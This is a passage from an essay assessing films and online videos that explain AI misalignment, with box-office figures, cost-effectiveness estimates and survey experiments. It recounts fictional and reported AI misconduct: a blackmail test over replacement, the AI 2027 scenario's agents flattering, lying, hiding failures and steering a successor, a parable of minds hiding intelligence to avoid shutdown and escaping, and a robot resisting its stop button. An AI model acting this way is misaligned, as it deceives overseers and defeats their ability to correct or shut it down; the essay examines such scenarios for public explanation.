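Tyrell says the makers wanted an anti-digital look, so they used drawings from Roher's notebook and stop-motion animation. This was a sensible choice for a subject that newspapers usually illustrate with the armed robots Tegmark complained about. According to Silverstein, some of the animations help explain complex ideas. Others depict Roher's conversations with his wife or an "anxiety mountain".

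### Ants without the highway

In published descriptions of *The AI Doc*, the closest thing to an explanation of misalignment comes from Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, an AI research group. He says that people don't hate ants, but if they want to build a highway over an anthill, the ants are out of luck. Like Bourgon's example of extinct species, the comparison illustrates how an AI could harm people without hating them. It doesn't explain where the AI's goal would come from, whereas the ball-bearing factory story does.

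The primer is useful because a system that nobody can fully inspect may have aims that nobody has noticed. A viewer who combined this with Leahy's ants would have a fair idea of the problem. But the film seems to spend very little time on how training can give a system an aim nobody chose. Reviewers described its blackmail test as the story of an AI that feared replacement or wanted to keep itself alive. Tallerico (2026) admires the film in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, but he describes AGI as the point when AI "no longer needs us" and worries about sentient machines. He may have held these ideas before he saw the film, but it apparently didn't change them.

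The makers wanted to explain what AI is, why it is good, why it is bad and what people need to know, and never promised a film about misalignment. Roher compared the task to making a film about "outer space or China or the Bible" in 90 minutes. Even without the animation and the scenes at home, splitting the 104 minutes equally among 40 interviewees would have given each about two and a half minutes. The film also covers unemployment, deepfakes, warfare, suicides linked to chatbots, and new medicines. Somebody who wants to understand misalignment would learn more from *Writing Doom*, which is almost entirely about that subject.

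### Out of date by the premiere

The producer Diane Becker said that *The AI Doc* was out of date "literally the minute we started making it". Harris predicts in the film that any example in it will look "absolutely clumsy" by the time it comes out. The interview with Altman was probably about a year old when the film screened at the Sundance festival in January 2026, because he tells Roher that he is "expecting in March" and he became a parent in 2025.

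Tyrell told Bui, in *Could AI Make This Documentary?*, that one of the biggest challenges was finding an "evergreen" version of the story that would outlast the news. Roher's family is presumably part of the solution, because expectant parents will still worry about the future after people have forgotten today's chatbots. Demonstrations of what AI can do become dated within months, but a clear example of how it goes wrong would have lasted too. OpenAI's circling boat dates from 2016, and the company still found it useful in 2026.

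The makers were also unlucky with their timing, because the break-in at Hugging Face came nearly four months after the film opened. By October there had been enough similar incidents that Democracy Now! raised them at the start of an interview in which Roher said, "I'm really scared".

### Fewer than seventy tickets per cinema

*The AI Doc* did poorly in cinemas. The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026) records that it opened in 786 cinemas and took $646,020 in its first weekend, placing twelfth. Takings fell 61 percent the next weekend, and the two-week total was $1,271,825. Assuming an average ticket price of $12, each cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets on average over the opening weekend, and about 106,000 people saw the film in two weeks. *The Day After* had nearly a thousand times as many viewers in one evening.

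These figures leave out everyone who watched *The AI Doc* at home, who may well be the majority of its viewers. The film came out on video on April 14 and later on the streaming service Peacock. Small public screenings continued for months. Dartmouth College showed it to a well-filled auditorium in May, and SLUG Magazine advertised an autumn screening in Utah (*The AI Doc*, 2026).

The makers hoped people would watch it together. Becker said the best part is when the lights go up and people want to talk, and Harris recommended seeing it with friends, a church group or colleagues. For viewers wondering what to do next, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* offers a discussion guide, seven principles for AI policy and design, and an invitation to join the Human Movement. Activists did much the same around *The Day After*, and the discussion may have mattered as much as the film.

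One of the film's main experts therefore helps lead an organisation that recruits from its audience. Harris says he has no financial stake in the film and only wants people to understand the situation. He also expects that 99 percent of people would say "That doesn't sound good" if they understood the basics. He may be right, but someone so sure of how people would react is an advocate, and viewers should know this when they hear him as one of 40 voices.

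### The trouble with balance

Critics disagreed about whether the film's fairness to all sides was a strength. ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) calls it a must-see and says its seemingly noncommittal approach also reflects how uncertain everyone is. Metro Weekly's *The AI Doc Explores Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the filmmakers let viewers draw their own conclusions, and concludes that the optimists sound naive. Tallerico wanted more about who would own the benefits and more time for harms already happening, such as apps that create fake nude pictures of real people.

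Pulliam-Moore (2026) complained of "too much access and not enough thought" in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, written for The Verge. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) reports that the professors who discussed the film after the college's screening welcomed its range of voices. But they agreed that it amplified hype and anxiety, which help AI companies attract investment and contracts.

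Alix Dunn, who presents the podcast Computer Says Maybe (2026), was the harshest. In her view, the film switches frantically between AI killing everyone and AI saving everyone, offers no evidence for either, and leaves the viewer stressed. She felt she had watched industry propaganda. She also says the makers admitted that they had approached the chief executives through people those executives liked, and that the companies' press offices were pleased with the results. Tremper describes a similar approach as slowly gaining trust. Both accounts could be true, since press offices rarely offer their chief executives to people they consider a threat. Dunn isn't a neutral critic, because she had helped with the research for a rival documentary, *Ghost in the Machine*.

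The charge of deference is partly fair. Roher did ask Altman a direct question, and Altman admitted in reply that he can't promise a good outcome. But Altman then stressed his company's safety testing, which Roher, an anxious father without expertise in the subject, was poorly placed to question. An interviewer who knew the subject could have asked what OpenAI would do if a model behaved well only when it detected a test. The makers chose an interviewer who could stand in for the ordinary viewer, which made the film easier to follow but limited how far it could challenge the executives.

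Roher denies that he avoided taking a position. He says he is not an optimist and doesn't expect an apocalypse, because the technology is "both at the same time". He takes comfort that people can still steer it. According to TechRepublic, the film ends by supporting international coordination, more openness from companies, legal accountability and regulation that can adapt. So the film takes a position on what people should do, but not on how likely a disaster is.

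The film's main problem is that it balances hope against fear. Somebody who expects AI to cure most diseases and somebody who expects it to kill everyone may agree about how powerful it will become and disagree only about whether developers will be able to make it do what they intend. Viewers need help with that question, but switching between cheerful and frightened experts makes the disagreement look like a difference in temperament. Dunn disagrees with both camps because she doubts that such powerful systems will arrive. *Ghost in the Machine* was made for people who share that doubt.

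### A film that rejects the premise

Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* premiered at Sundance on January 26, 2026, the day before *The AI Doc*. *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary* (Adams, 2026) describes it as a 110-minute essay film. Veatch also interviewed about 40 people, but over Zoom, and she paid for nearly everything herself. She told anlen and Cizek, in *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in ‘Ghost in the Machine’*, that people didn't want to fund this story and that a little grant money covered the archive footage.

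The film began with an invitation for Veatch to join a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Another member uploaded a selfie and asked for a scene of herself in an art gallery. The system kept her braids and outfit but repeatedly made her skin white. Veatch wrote to OpenAI about this and other stereotypes, and says it eventually referred her to an outside diversity specialist. She was stunned, because she thought she was reporting that the product didn't work.

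Veatch then turned to the history of the field. Her interviewees trace AI back to eugenics and argue that early statistics and intelligence testing served white supremacy. The film presents "artificial intelligence" as a term that researchers invented to raise money, and superintelligence as pseudoscience. Veatch calls it a lie that a computer can think and will replace humanity. Goldsmiths' *AI's deep political project revealed in new documentary* adds that the film places "AI safety gurus" in the same tradition as company founders and billionaire funders. A viewer who accepts this will probably treat any warning about a misaligned superintelligence as marketing.

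An idea's history can show why people found it attractive and who profited from it, but not whether it is false. Some founders of statistics had repellent opinions about race, yet researchers still use their methods to detect racial bias. Even if Veatch is right that machines can't think, models broke into Hugging Face six months after the premiere, and the company still had to deal with the damage.

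*Ghost in the Machine* is full of alignment failures. Bui reports that it opens with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and that soon began posting Nazi messages. Microsoft didn't want that, and the artist didn't want to be shown as white, so both cases count as alignment failures under the broad definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Veatch even blames the training data, much as researchers did with the CoinRun agent, though she would probably not welcome the comparison. The selfie would still be a good opening for a film about misalignment, because viewers can understand it without believing anything about superintelligence.

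Veatch also gives her audience something anyone can do right away. One of her interviewees, Jonathan Flowers, ends the film by advising people to ask why a task needs AI, and Veatch tells them to refuse the technology if they can't think of an answer. She calls films about existential risk "toothless" because she thinks they will have no effect on power. Dunn adds that such films in effect tell ordinary people to leave the thinking to experts. This criticism deserves attention because Powell's survey found a link between despair and political apathy. But refusing to use a chatbot has little bearing on how a company trains its next model, so refusal is a better response to Veatch's concerns than to misalignment.

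Veatch planned to release the film on PBS, the US public broadcaster, and to make it free on the PBS YouTube channel for 90 days. The official website, Ghost in the Machine (2026), now lists that channel among the places to watch it. Emily Bender contributed to both this film and *The AI Doc*. In *The AI Doc* she disagrees with dozens of people who take AGI seriously, while nearly everyone in Veatch's film agrees with her. She doesn't argue the point at length with someone who expects superintelligence in either film, though such a conversation might have helped viewers of both.

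### Founders who changed their minds

Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which premiered at the Tribeca festival in New York on June 6, 2026, relies on people who built the technology. The British Council (2026) lists the film at 128 minutes and calls it the "definitive documentary on AI's origins". According to Weitzman's (2026) review, Holt interviews scientists, programmers and entrepreneurs who have dramatically changed their minds about AI over the years. He begins with Geoffrey Hinton, a 78-year-old Nobel laureate who helped create modern AI and now says that his main mission is to warn people about it.

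A person who has changed their mind makes a better character than a pundit whose views have never changed. Hinton is also a more convincing witness than most, because he has little to gain from calling his life's work dangerous. But viewers learn from his change of mind only that a well-informed man is worried. To learn about misalignment, they would need to hear what he noticed that changed his mind, preferably along with the views of a colleague who noticed the same thing and stayed calm. Weitzman found the film enlightening, but she thought its scariest subject might be the people who created AI. Critics said much the same about *Artificial*, so films about AI's founders evidently tend to focus on the founders' characters.

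### Two people with a camera

*Making God* began inside the AI safety community. Its director, Mike Narouei, used to make online films for Control AI, a campaign group. Its executive producer, Connor Axiotes, has worked as a political adviser and for Conjecture, an AI safety company. They want to reach people who may know nothing about AI except ChatGPT, and they modelled the film partly on *Blackfish* and *Seaspiracy*, two documentaries that made many viewers angry about how people treat sea animals.

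The filmmakers' crowdfunding appeal on Manifund, *Geoffrey Hinton & Yoshua Bengio Interviews Secured, Funding Still Needed*, sets a conservative target of 8 million viewers and an optimistic one of at least 25 million. Eight million is only 4 percent of the 200 million people who subscribe to the big streaming services, but the estimate assumes that one of those services buys the film. The filmmakers also promised to survey viewers' understanding of AI risk before and after they watch. If published, the results will be better evidence than the anecdote about a producer's father.

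In spring 2025 the film's two makers asked for £226,500 (about $293,000) to cover three months of work, including £87,000 for the crew and £15,000 each for themselves. A single interview with the AI critic Gary Marcus cost just over $17,000, because they wanted footage good enough for Netflix and used four cameras and a crew of nine or ten. Later that year, Axiotes estimated that finishing the film would cost about $500,000 more. By March 2026 they had raised or secured about $1.6 million, some of it from a co-production deal with a British company whose recent documentaries went to Netflix. They closed the appeal in July because they had all the money the film needed.

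In July, Axiotes expected to finish *Making God* by the end of 2026. In late November, he told a prospective donor that they would finish it early in 2027 and had already submitted it to several festivals. Asked about the chances of selling it to a major streaming service, he said he couldn't give an honest number.

The original appeal describes an "objective and truth-seeking" inquiry into whether people should be worried or optimistic, but it also says that the makers are already worried, that AI companies seem to be putting capabilities before safety, and that viewers might one day protest or contact their legislators. A documentary can be honest and still have a point of view, but its audience should know that the makers had reached their main conclusion before they started filming. By March 2026, Axiotes was calling *Making God* a film about "people power" and democratic accountability.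 That focus probably makes it a better film for a movement, but it leaves less room to explain how an AI system comes to pursue the wrong goal.

### Deepfakes and the end of the world

During fundraising for *Making God*, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk, publicly gave a personal opinion of the project. The grantmaker thought that a good documentary could be very valuable, but that it is easy to mislead people and a misleading film would do slightly more harm than good. The grantmaker mainly worried that the film might blur deepfakes with global catastrophes. The grantmaker also disliked some earlier campaigns, including some on deepfakes, by organisations where team members had worked, but didn't know whether those members had been involved.

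A filmmaker might cut quickly from a deepfake to an AI catastrophe to make the catastrophe feel more real, since most viewers have seen a deepfake and nobody has seen such a catastrophe. But deepfakes are a form of misuse, and a viewer who confuses them with misalignment could support a ban on deepfakes and believe the ban had dealt with both.

Axiotes replied that they did not intend to conflate the two. He said non-technical people feel more at risk of losing their jobs than of seeing the world end. The film would therefore explain the threat to jobs and also show that the AI that might automate them could help terrorists create biological weapons. He thought his former employers had done good work on the whole, but said he and Narouei had their own way of communicating.

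This reply fairly answers the worry about scale, since a plague is clearly a much larger harm than unemployment. It is less helpful on misalignment, because a terrorist using a biological weapon is another case of misuse. A film that followed this plan could move from lost office jobs to mass death without mentioning a system that pursues the wrong goal. Another participant in the discussion thought that including deepfakes might help build a broader coalition. The grantmaker did not object to coalitions or to including smaller harms, as long as the filmmakers were open about their motives, and on balance considered the project quite promising.

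*The AI Doc* received nearly the opposite criticism. Although it includes plenty of deepfakes, both Tallerico and the Dartmouth panel wanted more about present harms. These demands are compatible with the grantmaker's, because a documentary can cover both deepfakes and extinction as long as it makes clear when it moves from one to the other.

### Machine God, for people in power

*Machine God* is by Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, with the writer John Greer and the AI researcher Lei Huang. They have financed it themselves. Manifund's *Machine God Documentary Film* says they especially want "elites and people in power" to understand existential risk as well as job losses. They plan to explain recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over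 more of what they do. They also plan to cover alignment, so this film may come closest to the subject.

By August 2026 the filmmakers had finished filming and sent a rough cut to the Sundance and SXSW festivals. They are asking for money to repair the sound, adjust the colour, improve the titles and pay for festival fees and promotion. In *Machine God*, on his own podcast, Hsu spends nearly 20 minutes on a chapter about "techno capital" and the plea for a pause in AI development, and just over four on recursive self-improvement. The film may divide its time differently, but politics seems to take up much of the time even in conversations among people who set out to explain the technology.

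A film for people in power doesn't need a large audience. *WarGames* influenced Washington through one viewer, President Reagan. An official who watches *Machine God* may, like Reagan, ask an adviser whether it could really happen, and the adviser may not share the film's assumptions. Many of the film's interviewees, including Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and the AI safety educator Rob Miles, are well known for warning about AI. The economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson add some variety, but a few more sceptics would better prepare the official for the adviser's answer.

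Hsu and his colleagues think the most likely failure is too few viewers. In *SB-1047 Documentary*, Trazzi looks back on a recent example, his film about a Californian AI safety bill, with Narouei as artistic director. The film took 27 weeks to make, and professionals liked it, but fewer people watched it than he had expected. Next time he would arrange distribution before starting, spend more on marketing and explain the subject more clearly for a wider audience. Austin Chen, who commented on the appeal for *Machine God*, wanted its makers to go ahead but worried that *The AI Doc* might already have covered the same ground. He also doubted that a film of talking heads would appeal as widely as an online video, and mentioned one about an imagined future called *AI 2027*.

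## What can online animation and scenario videos do that cinema cannot?

The online video that Austin Chen mentioned is Aric Floyd's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. It came out on July 9, 2025, on AI in Context, a new YouTube channel from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The team expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, reports 8.9 million by December 24, and the channel announced in 2026 that the video had passed 10 million. The video cost about $160,000, including staff time, compared with $40 million for *Artificial*.

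An online view usually involves less watching time than a cinema ticket, though. People had watched the video for about 1.4 million hours by that December, so the average view lasted less than ten minutes. *The AI Doc* sold roughly 106,000 tickets in its first two weeks, which amounts to about 184,000 hours if every buyer stayed for all 104 minutes. The video's total is more than seven times as large, but it covers a longer period, and the ticket figure excludes home viewing.

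Online videos about misalignment mostly take the form of a parable, a presenter's explanation or a dramatised forecast. Floyd's video is a forecast.

### People in the computer

Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024), adapted from a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a parable that puts people in the position of an AI. In a world where one person in a thousand is as intelligent as Einstein, the stars start to flicker, one every 1.005 seconds. People read the flickers as binary code, and after about seven weeks they have a complete picture of something in another universe. Another picture follows every ten years, and physicists work out most of that universe's laws from the first few. Later generations realise that rather unintelligent five-dimensional creatures are simulating their world on a computer and trying to teach them to say "rock".

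The creatures could switch the simulation off, so people hide how clever they are. People say "rock", which pleases the creatures, who soon connect them to their own version of the internet. People then send a few forged emails and get someone to make proteins that assemble into tiny machines that people control. By then people have been working for a million years, but only about three hours have passed for the creatures.

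The film shows deceptive behaviour leading to loss of control, with staying switched on as the instrumental goal. Unlike most stories about a confined AI, it makes the motive easy to understand, because any viewer can see why they would want to get out of a box that somebody else can turn off. The ten-year wait between pictures also makes a difference in speed easy to grasp. But nobody trained these people and accidentally gave them the wrong goal, so the film shows what a misaligned system might do but almost nothing about how it would become misaligned.

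The film's published script never mentions AI, so viewers also need to know beforehand that the film is about it. One commenter under *That Alien Message The Animation* wrote, "I assume this is meant to illustrate AI risk. If so, yes, I'm terrified." Another wanted to work out how many fingers the aliens have. These comments come from LessWrong, where readers are more likely than almost anyone to recognize that the film is about AI.

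In the discussion of the essay that called for an AGI blockbuster, one reader found *That Alien Message* brilliant but listed reasons it might not persuade people. The reader thought its message wasn't explicit enough. It isn't set in our reality, so viewers have nobody to identify with or feel protective of. The narrator also leaves them no room to observe and form an opinion, which could feel condescending to someone who disagrees.

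The complaint about the message is only partly right, since research on narrative persuasion suggests that a hidden message meets less resistance. Viewers still have to find the message, though, and one line at the end would help. The setting does give viewers somebody to identify with, the clever people in the simulation. This may be worse than having nobody, because viewers end up cheering for the system that escapes. Few will mourn its victims, who have tentacles and are not very intelligent.

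The complaint about the narrator seems fair. He often announces a foolish reaction, then says he was just kidding because the people of this world are too sensible for that. He answers doubts that a few pictures could reveal the physics of a universe by saying that the physicists were undeterred. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum had this kind of doubt, and thought nobody could work out how a creature reproduces by watching it touch a rock. The critic also pointed out that the people in the story have a whole universe to compute with, while an AI has only the computers its makers provide. Earlier, weaker AI systems would probably also have given those makers some warning. Another reader defended the story as a reasonable way to think about systems far more capable than people. The point about warnings looks stronger since the break-in at Hugging Face, because the creatures never had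 an incident like that to learn from.

### A robot, a baby and a cup of tea

Robert Miles has made videos about AI safety for about ten years, mostly by talking to a camera. In a 2017 video about the stop-button problem for the computer science channel Computerphile, he imagines a robot whose owner has asked it for a cup of tea. A baby is in the robot's way, so the owner reaches for its big red stop button. The robot fights the owner off because it can't make tea if it is switched off.

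Miles then tries to repair the design. If the robot gets as much reward for being switched off as for making tea, it will press the button itself straight away because that is quicker. If only the owner can press the button, the robot has a reason to trick or frighten the owner into pressing it. The ball-bearing factory has the same problem, but an example with a baby gets people's attention faster.

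An online video can show an alignment failure by going through proposed fixes, each of which sounds sensible for a few seconds. A viewer who thinks of a better fix can pause the video and test it. Viewers only need to know that designers give such a system a score to maximise. *Writing Doom* explains failures in much the same way, but it needs a cast of actors. A presenter can also say directly that an example is simplified, which a character in a drama can hardly do.

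Like the factory story, the example gives little idea of how a trained system gets its goals. It also suits a particular audience. Marcus Abramovitch, who has tried to measure the value of such videos, describes Computerphile's viewers as largely young people who like working on academic problems in their spare time. Other people may stop watching before the second repair.

### Agents 2, 3 and 4

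Floyd's video dramatises *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. According to the transcript in Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, each helping to build the next.

The agents become misaligned gradually. Agent 2's goals mostly match its makers', but it tends to flatter people. Agent 3 uses statistical tricks to make poor results look better and sometimes lies to hide its failures. The safety team sees less lying over time but can't tell whether Agent 3 has become more honest or better at hiding its lies. Agent 4 knows that its goals differ from people's, and it plans to make Agent 5 serve its own goals instead of the company's.

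The safety team finds evidence of this, but not proof. A ten-member committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent 4, and Floyd asks viewers to pause the video and consider how they would vote. A cinema audience can't pause the film to do this. In the scenario's main ending, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent 4, and humanity eventually dies out.

The safety team's data is the best part of the explanation, because a fall in detected lying has two possible causes and Floyd tells viewers which one is right. He warns that he is giving them a God's-eye view and that a member of the public living through these events would know little about what was happening.

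After introducing Agent 4, Floyd stops the story to explain its misalignment, which he admits might seem to have come out of nowhere. Developers train an AI system on its behaviour, so a system that behaves well may only be trying to look good, like a job applicant who claims to love the company but just wants to get paid. To separate "wanting" from consciousness, Floyd says he doesn't think the Volkswagen group is alive, but he does think it wants less regulation.

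The video defines its terms as it goes, so viewers need very little background, but they have to accept a lot. Messinger lists YouTube complaints that it was too speculative, alarmist and too credulous about what language models can do. She also mentions a critique by Matt Reardon, mostly about the video's failure to make an argument. This criticism is fair, because a scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent without giving a sceptic much reason to expect it. The video does have more emotional force than the text. One person who had already read *AI 2027* commented under Messinger and Floyd's *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that watching the video affected them more.

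Unlike a parable, a dated forecast can also go out of date. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent 2 in January 2027 and finishes Agent 3 that March. Viewers who find the video later can compare it with what happened. If the dates are wrong, some of them will probably dismiss the explanation of misalignment too, even though it doesn't depend on the dates.

### What a dollar buys

Many of these channels depend on donations. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to work out which of them give donors the most for their money. They start with the time people spend watching and multiply it by three weights for quality:

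Score per dollar = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message ÷ cost

The audience weight is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence or more useful skills. Fidelity covers how well a video conveys its point and how important that point is. The message weight ranges from 1, for exactly what the donor wants people to hear, to −1, for the opposite.

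For Miles, they estimated 31.6 million minutes of viewing at a cost of $1 million ($100,000 a year for ten years), or 31.6 minutes per dollar. They gave his audience a weight of 12. His fidelity weight is 1 because they measured fidelity against his average video. For a donor who agrees with him completely, the message weight is also 1, so his score is 31.6 × 12, or about 380.

All three weights are judgements. The 12 is based largely on the answers of about 50 people whom Abramovitch asked to name AI safety YouTubers, most of whom he met at two San Francisco gatherings popular with people interested in AI safety. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. But a survey of people already interested in AI safety can't show how many others watched Miles and then forgot about it. Michaël Trazzi, whose own channels scored badly, suggested that Miles comes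 to mind first because he was the earliest.

Corrections to the underlying data could change the scores even more than different weights might. In the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's estimate, Miles wrote that he had received only about $300,000 and that they had left out his Computerphile videos, which account for most of his viewing. He put his total viewing at up to 143.7 million minutes. Together, these corrections would multiply his score by nearly 15, to more than 5,500. Chen replied that their $1 million figure was supposed to include the value of Miles's own time. Trazzi calculated that the score for his TikTok clips should be 389 instead of 18. Since Abramovitch and Chen put good channels at 150 to 300, errors of this size could easily reorder their list.

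Their comparisons with other ways of buying attention are more robust. Paying people the average global wage to watch videos would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement buys about 8. By December 2025, Floyd's video had reached about 525 minutes per dollar before any weighting. The same team's next video, about the time the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and had 2.7 million views, or about 145 minutes per dollar. It had been out for three months less, but new views of both had slowed by then. The topic probably explains part of the difference, because a BBC video about *AI 2027* was also unusually successful.

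Viewing minutes may be the wrong unit for comparing channels. A commenter ranked them by views per dollar instead, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 views per dollar, compared with 7 for Miles and 5 for Rational Animations, which has spent about $4.4 million. Messinger thinks an hour of watching could be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website.

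If the aim is action, the most impressive video may be a small one by the channel Siliconversations. It urged people to email their political representatives about AI, and about 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails. Trazzi reports that a video by Rational Animations and ControlAI, the campaign group behind the emailing tool, had 1.4 million views but produced fewer emails. He attributes this to the smaller video being entirely about emailing representatives.

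Abramovitch and Chen didn't want their estimate to cause large shifts in funding, but Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* already uses a figure of this kind, about 120 viewer minutes per dollar, to argue for paying twenty people to make such videos for three months. Chen has an interest in this work. He wrote in the newsletter version of the estimate that his organisation, Manifund, funds AI safety videos and might run a fellowship at Mox.

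### Eighty minutes at home

*Lethal Intelligence Guide (Part 1)* is an 80-minute animated film by an anonymous maker. It received an honourable mention in the contest that *Writing Doom* won. According to the Future of Life Institute, the maker wants existential risk to become "a dinner-time conversation in every household". One judge struggled to stay engaged and suggested turning the film into a series and making it more emotional. Another called it a long labour of love, but thought the production wasn't quite good enough for a movie.

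*Lethal Intelligence* runs for eighty minutes, which would be short for a cinema feature, but people watching at home are more likely to stop early than people who have paid for a seat. The average view of Floyd's video covered 29 percent of it. At the same rate, the average view of *Lethal Intelligence* would end after 23 minutes.

Losing viewers early matters more for misalignment than for most subjects, because the explanation takes several steps. Roughly halfway through his video, Floyd explains how training could have produced Agent 4's goals. The 29 percent average combines people who left almost immediately with people who watched to the end, but a large share of those 8.9 million views must have stopped before that explanation. Those viewers may remember a race with China and a frightening AI, much as they would after a thriller.

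Making every video shorter wouldn't necessarily help. Abramovitch would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes, because he doubts that anyone acts on a one-minute clip. Several commenters thought the first minute was worth much more than the hundredth. Messinger pointed out that some stories take 45 minutes to tell. The judge's idea of a series seems a reasonable compromise for *Lethal Intelligence*, although each episode would have to attract its own audience.

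### After the upload

YouTube gives video makers a graph of the share of viewers still watching at each moment, and TikTok has a similar one. On Trazzi's most popular clip, 18 percent of viewers were still there at the halfway point and 10 percent at the end. Film studios hold test screenings, but once a film opens they mostly learn how many tickets it sold. The YouTube and TikTok graphs don't show why people left or whether those who stayed understood anything. Finding that out would take a controlled test.

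Online makers can also make changes after release, though mainly to how a video is packaged. *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails* describes testing dozens of cover images for each video, most of them made after launch, in tests that run for about six hours. Graphs do surprisingly well on these covers, so killer robots aren't the only images that attract clicks. The video itself is harder to fix because YouTube doesn't let makers replace it with a corrected version at the same address. An error can therefore remain through ten million views, with a correction below the video that few people read.

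Finding mistakes in the script costs less than finding them in the finished video. For a planned 12-minute overview with Miles, the team behind an AI safety website posted a draft script and a survey on a forum. They asked readers to send both to skeptical friends and relatives, who are a better test audience than the forum's readers.

The space below an online video can hold sources and explanations that would slow the video down if they were included in it. Rational Animations used the description and a pinned comment under another Yudkowsky adaptation, *The Power of Intelligence*, to explain its connection to AI alignment. The channel could do the same for *That Alien Message*, but this would only help people who scroll down.

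Comments can also influence the next video. Floyd's video had about 35,000 comments by December 2025. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one viewer said it had left them feeling powerless and asked for practical steps in later videos. For its third long video, about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the channel tried to make the next steps clearer and built a web page for them. It also interviewed people with a range of views on the book. One viewer praised the narration and production but complained that the video never made clear why its fictional AI, Sable, acted as it did. This is a serious gap in a video about misalignment, and the channel could not have learned of it from view counts.

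## What do experiments say about the effect on viewers?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of *The AI Doc* or any other full-length film about misalignment, though a small one could easily have escaped notice. Such a test would randomly assign people to watch the film or a different one, then question both groups. The closest experiments used still pictures, headlines, articles and news clips. They mostly measured how worried people were or what they wanted governments to do, and hardly ever whether people could explain why an AI system might pursue the wrong goal.

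### A picture of Skynet

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment conducted in March 2020 as part of a national survey of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some then read that AI might solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. Participants also saw either an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, two friendly robots, film villains (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron from the *Avengers* series), or no picture. The four text conditions and four picture conditions made 16 groups of about 120 people.

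The film villains by themselves made no clear difference to support for AI. People who read only the hopeful sentence supported AI slightly more than people who read only the alarming one, by 0.17 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). If you picked one person at random from each group, the reader of the hopeful sentence would be the more favourable of the two about 55 percent of the time. Neither group differed clearly from people who read no extra sentence.

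The pictures did seem to matter in combination with the text. Support was lowest among people who saw Skynet and Ultron next to the alarming sentence, and highest among those who saw the household gadgets next to the hopeful one. The gap was about half a point on a five-point scale. This overstates the effect, because it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest groups of that size. But the statistical test for a combined effect was significant, so pictures of killer robots probably do add to the effect of a written warning.

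This result modestly supports researchers who object to the Terminator pictures in newspapers. But they object mainly to what such pictures teach people, which a question about support for AI can't measure. People who glance at a photograph also don't have time to become absorbed in a story, which is supposed to be the advantage of film.

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tried reminding people of films instead. They published the experiment in *International Studies Quarterly* and describe it on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of Hollywood hits they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half were asked this before the questions about autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. Opposition to the weapons didn't differ significantly between the two groups, although it should have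 been higher in the first group if memories of such films make people afraid of the weapons. Calling the weapons "killer robots" had no significant effect either. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for a ban campaign didn't depend on whether its name included those words.

Heavy viewers of science fiction were an exception. They were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened this tendency among the keenest of them. Carpenter and Young randomised the order of the questions but not how much science fiction people had grown up watching, so something other than the films may have caused the difference.

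The experiment also didn't directly test the effect of a film about misalignment. A reminder can only bring back what people have already learned from films. If *The Terminator* made the whole country slightly more nervous in 1984, both halves of the sample were already affected, and comparing them would miss it. The subject was also closer to misuse, as in *Slaughterbots*. Campaigners can still conclude that mentioning killer robots once is unlikely to frighten anyone who wasn't already frightened.

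Films may still shape how people picture AI. In an experiment for a thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev found that short texts about the promise or danger of AI changed few opinions. But participants' answers in their own words suggested that they understood AI partly through the threatening computers and killer robots they had seen in entertainment. A person can associate AI with these images and still support it.

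### People who watch a lot of robots

Two surveys asked about films that people had chosen to watch. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) reports answers from 132 visitors to the London Secret Cinema in June 2010 and another 155 people online. They said which of 12 robot films they had seen and how they felt about robots. The Secret Cinema visitors had bought tickets without knowing that the film would be *Blade Runner*, and they answered before meeting a robot, brought by Riek, that copied people's facial expressions.

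People who had seen more of the films had more positive attitudes to robots, although about half the films portrayed robots negatively. The correlation between films seen and negative attitudes was −0.28, so the number of films accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in attitudes. But people who like robots presumably watch more films about them. Riek and colleagues raise a similar possibility. They also didn't ask participants how recently they had seen a film or whether they had watched it to the end. Their result is consistent with Carpenter and Young's, since science fiction fans can like robots and still not want to arm them.

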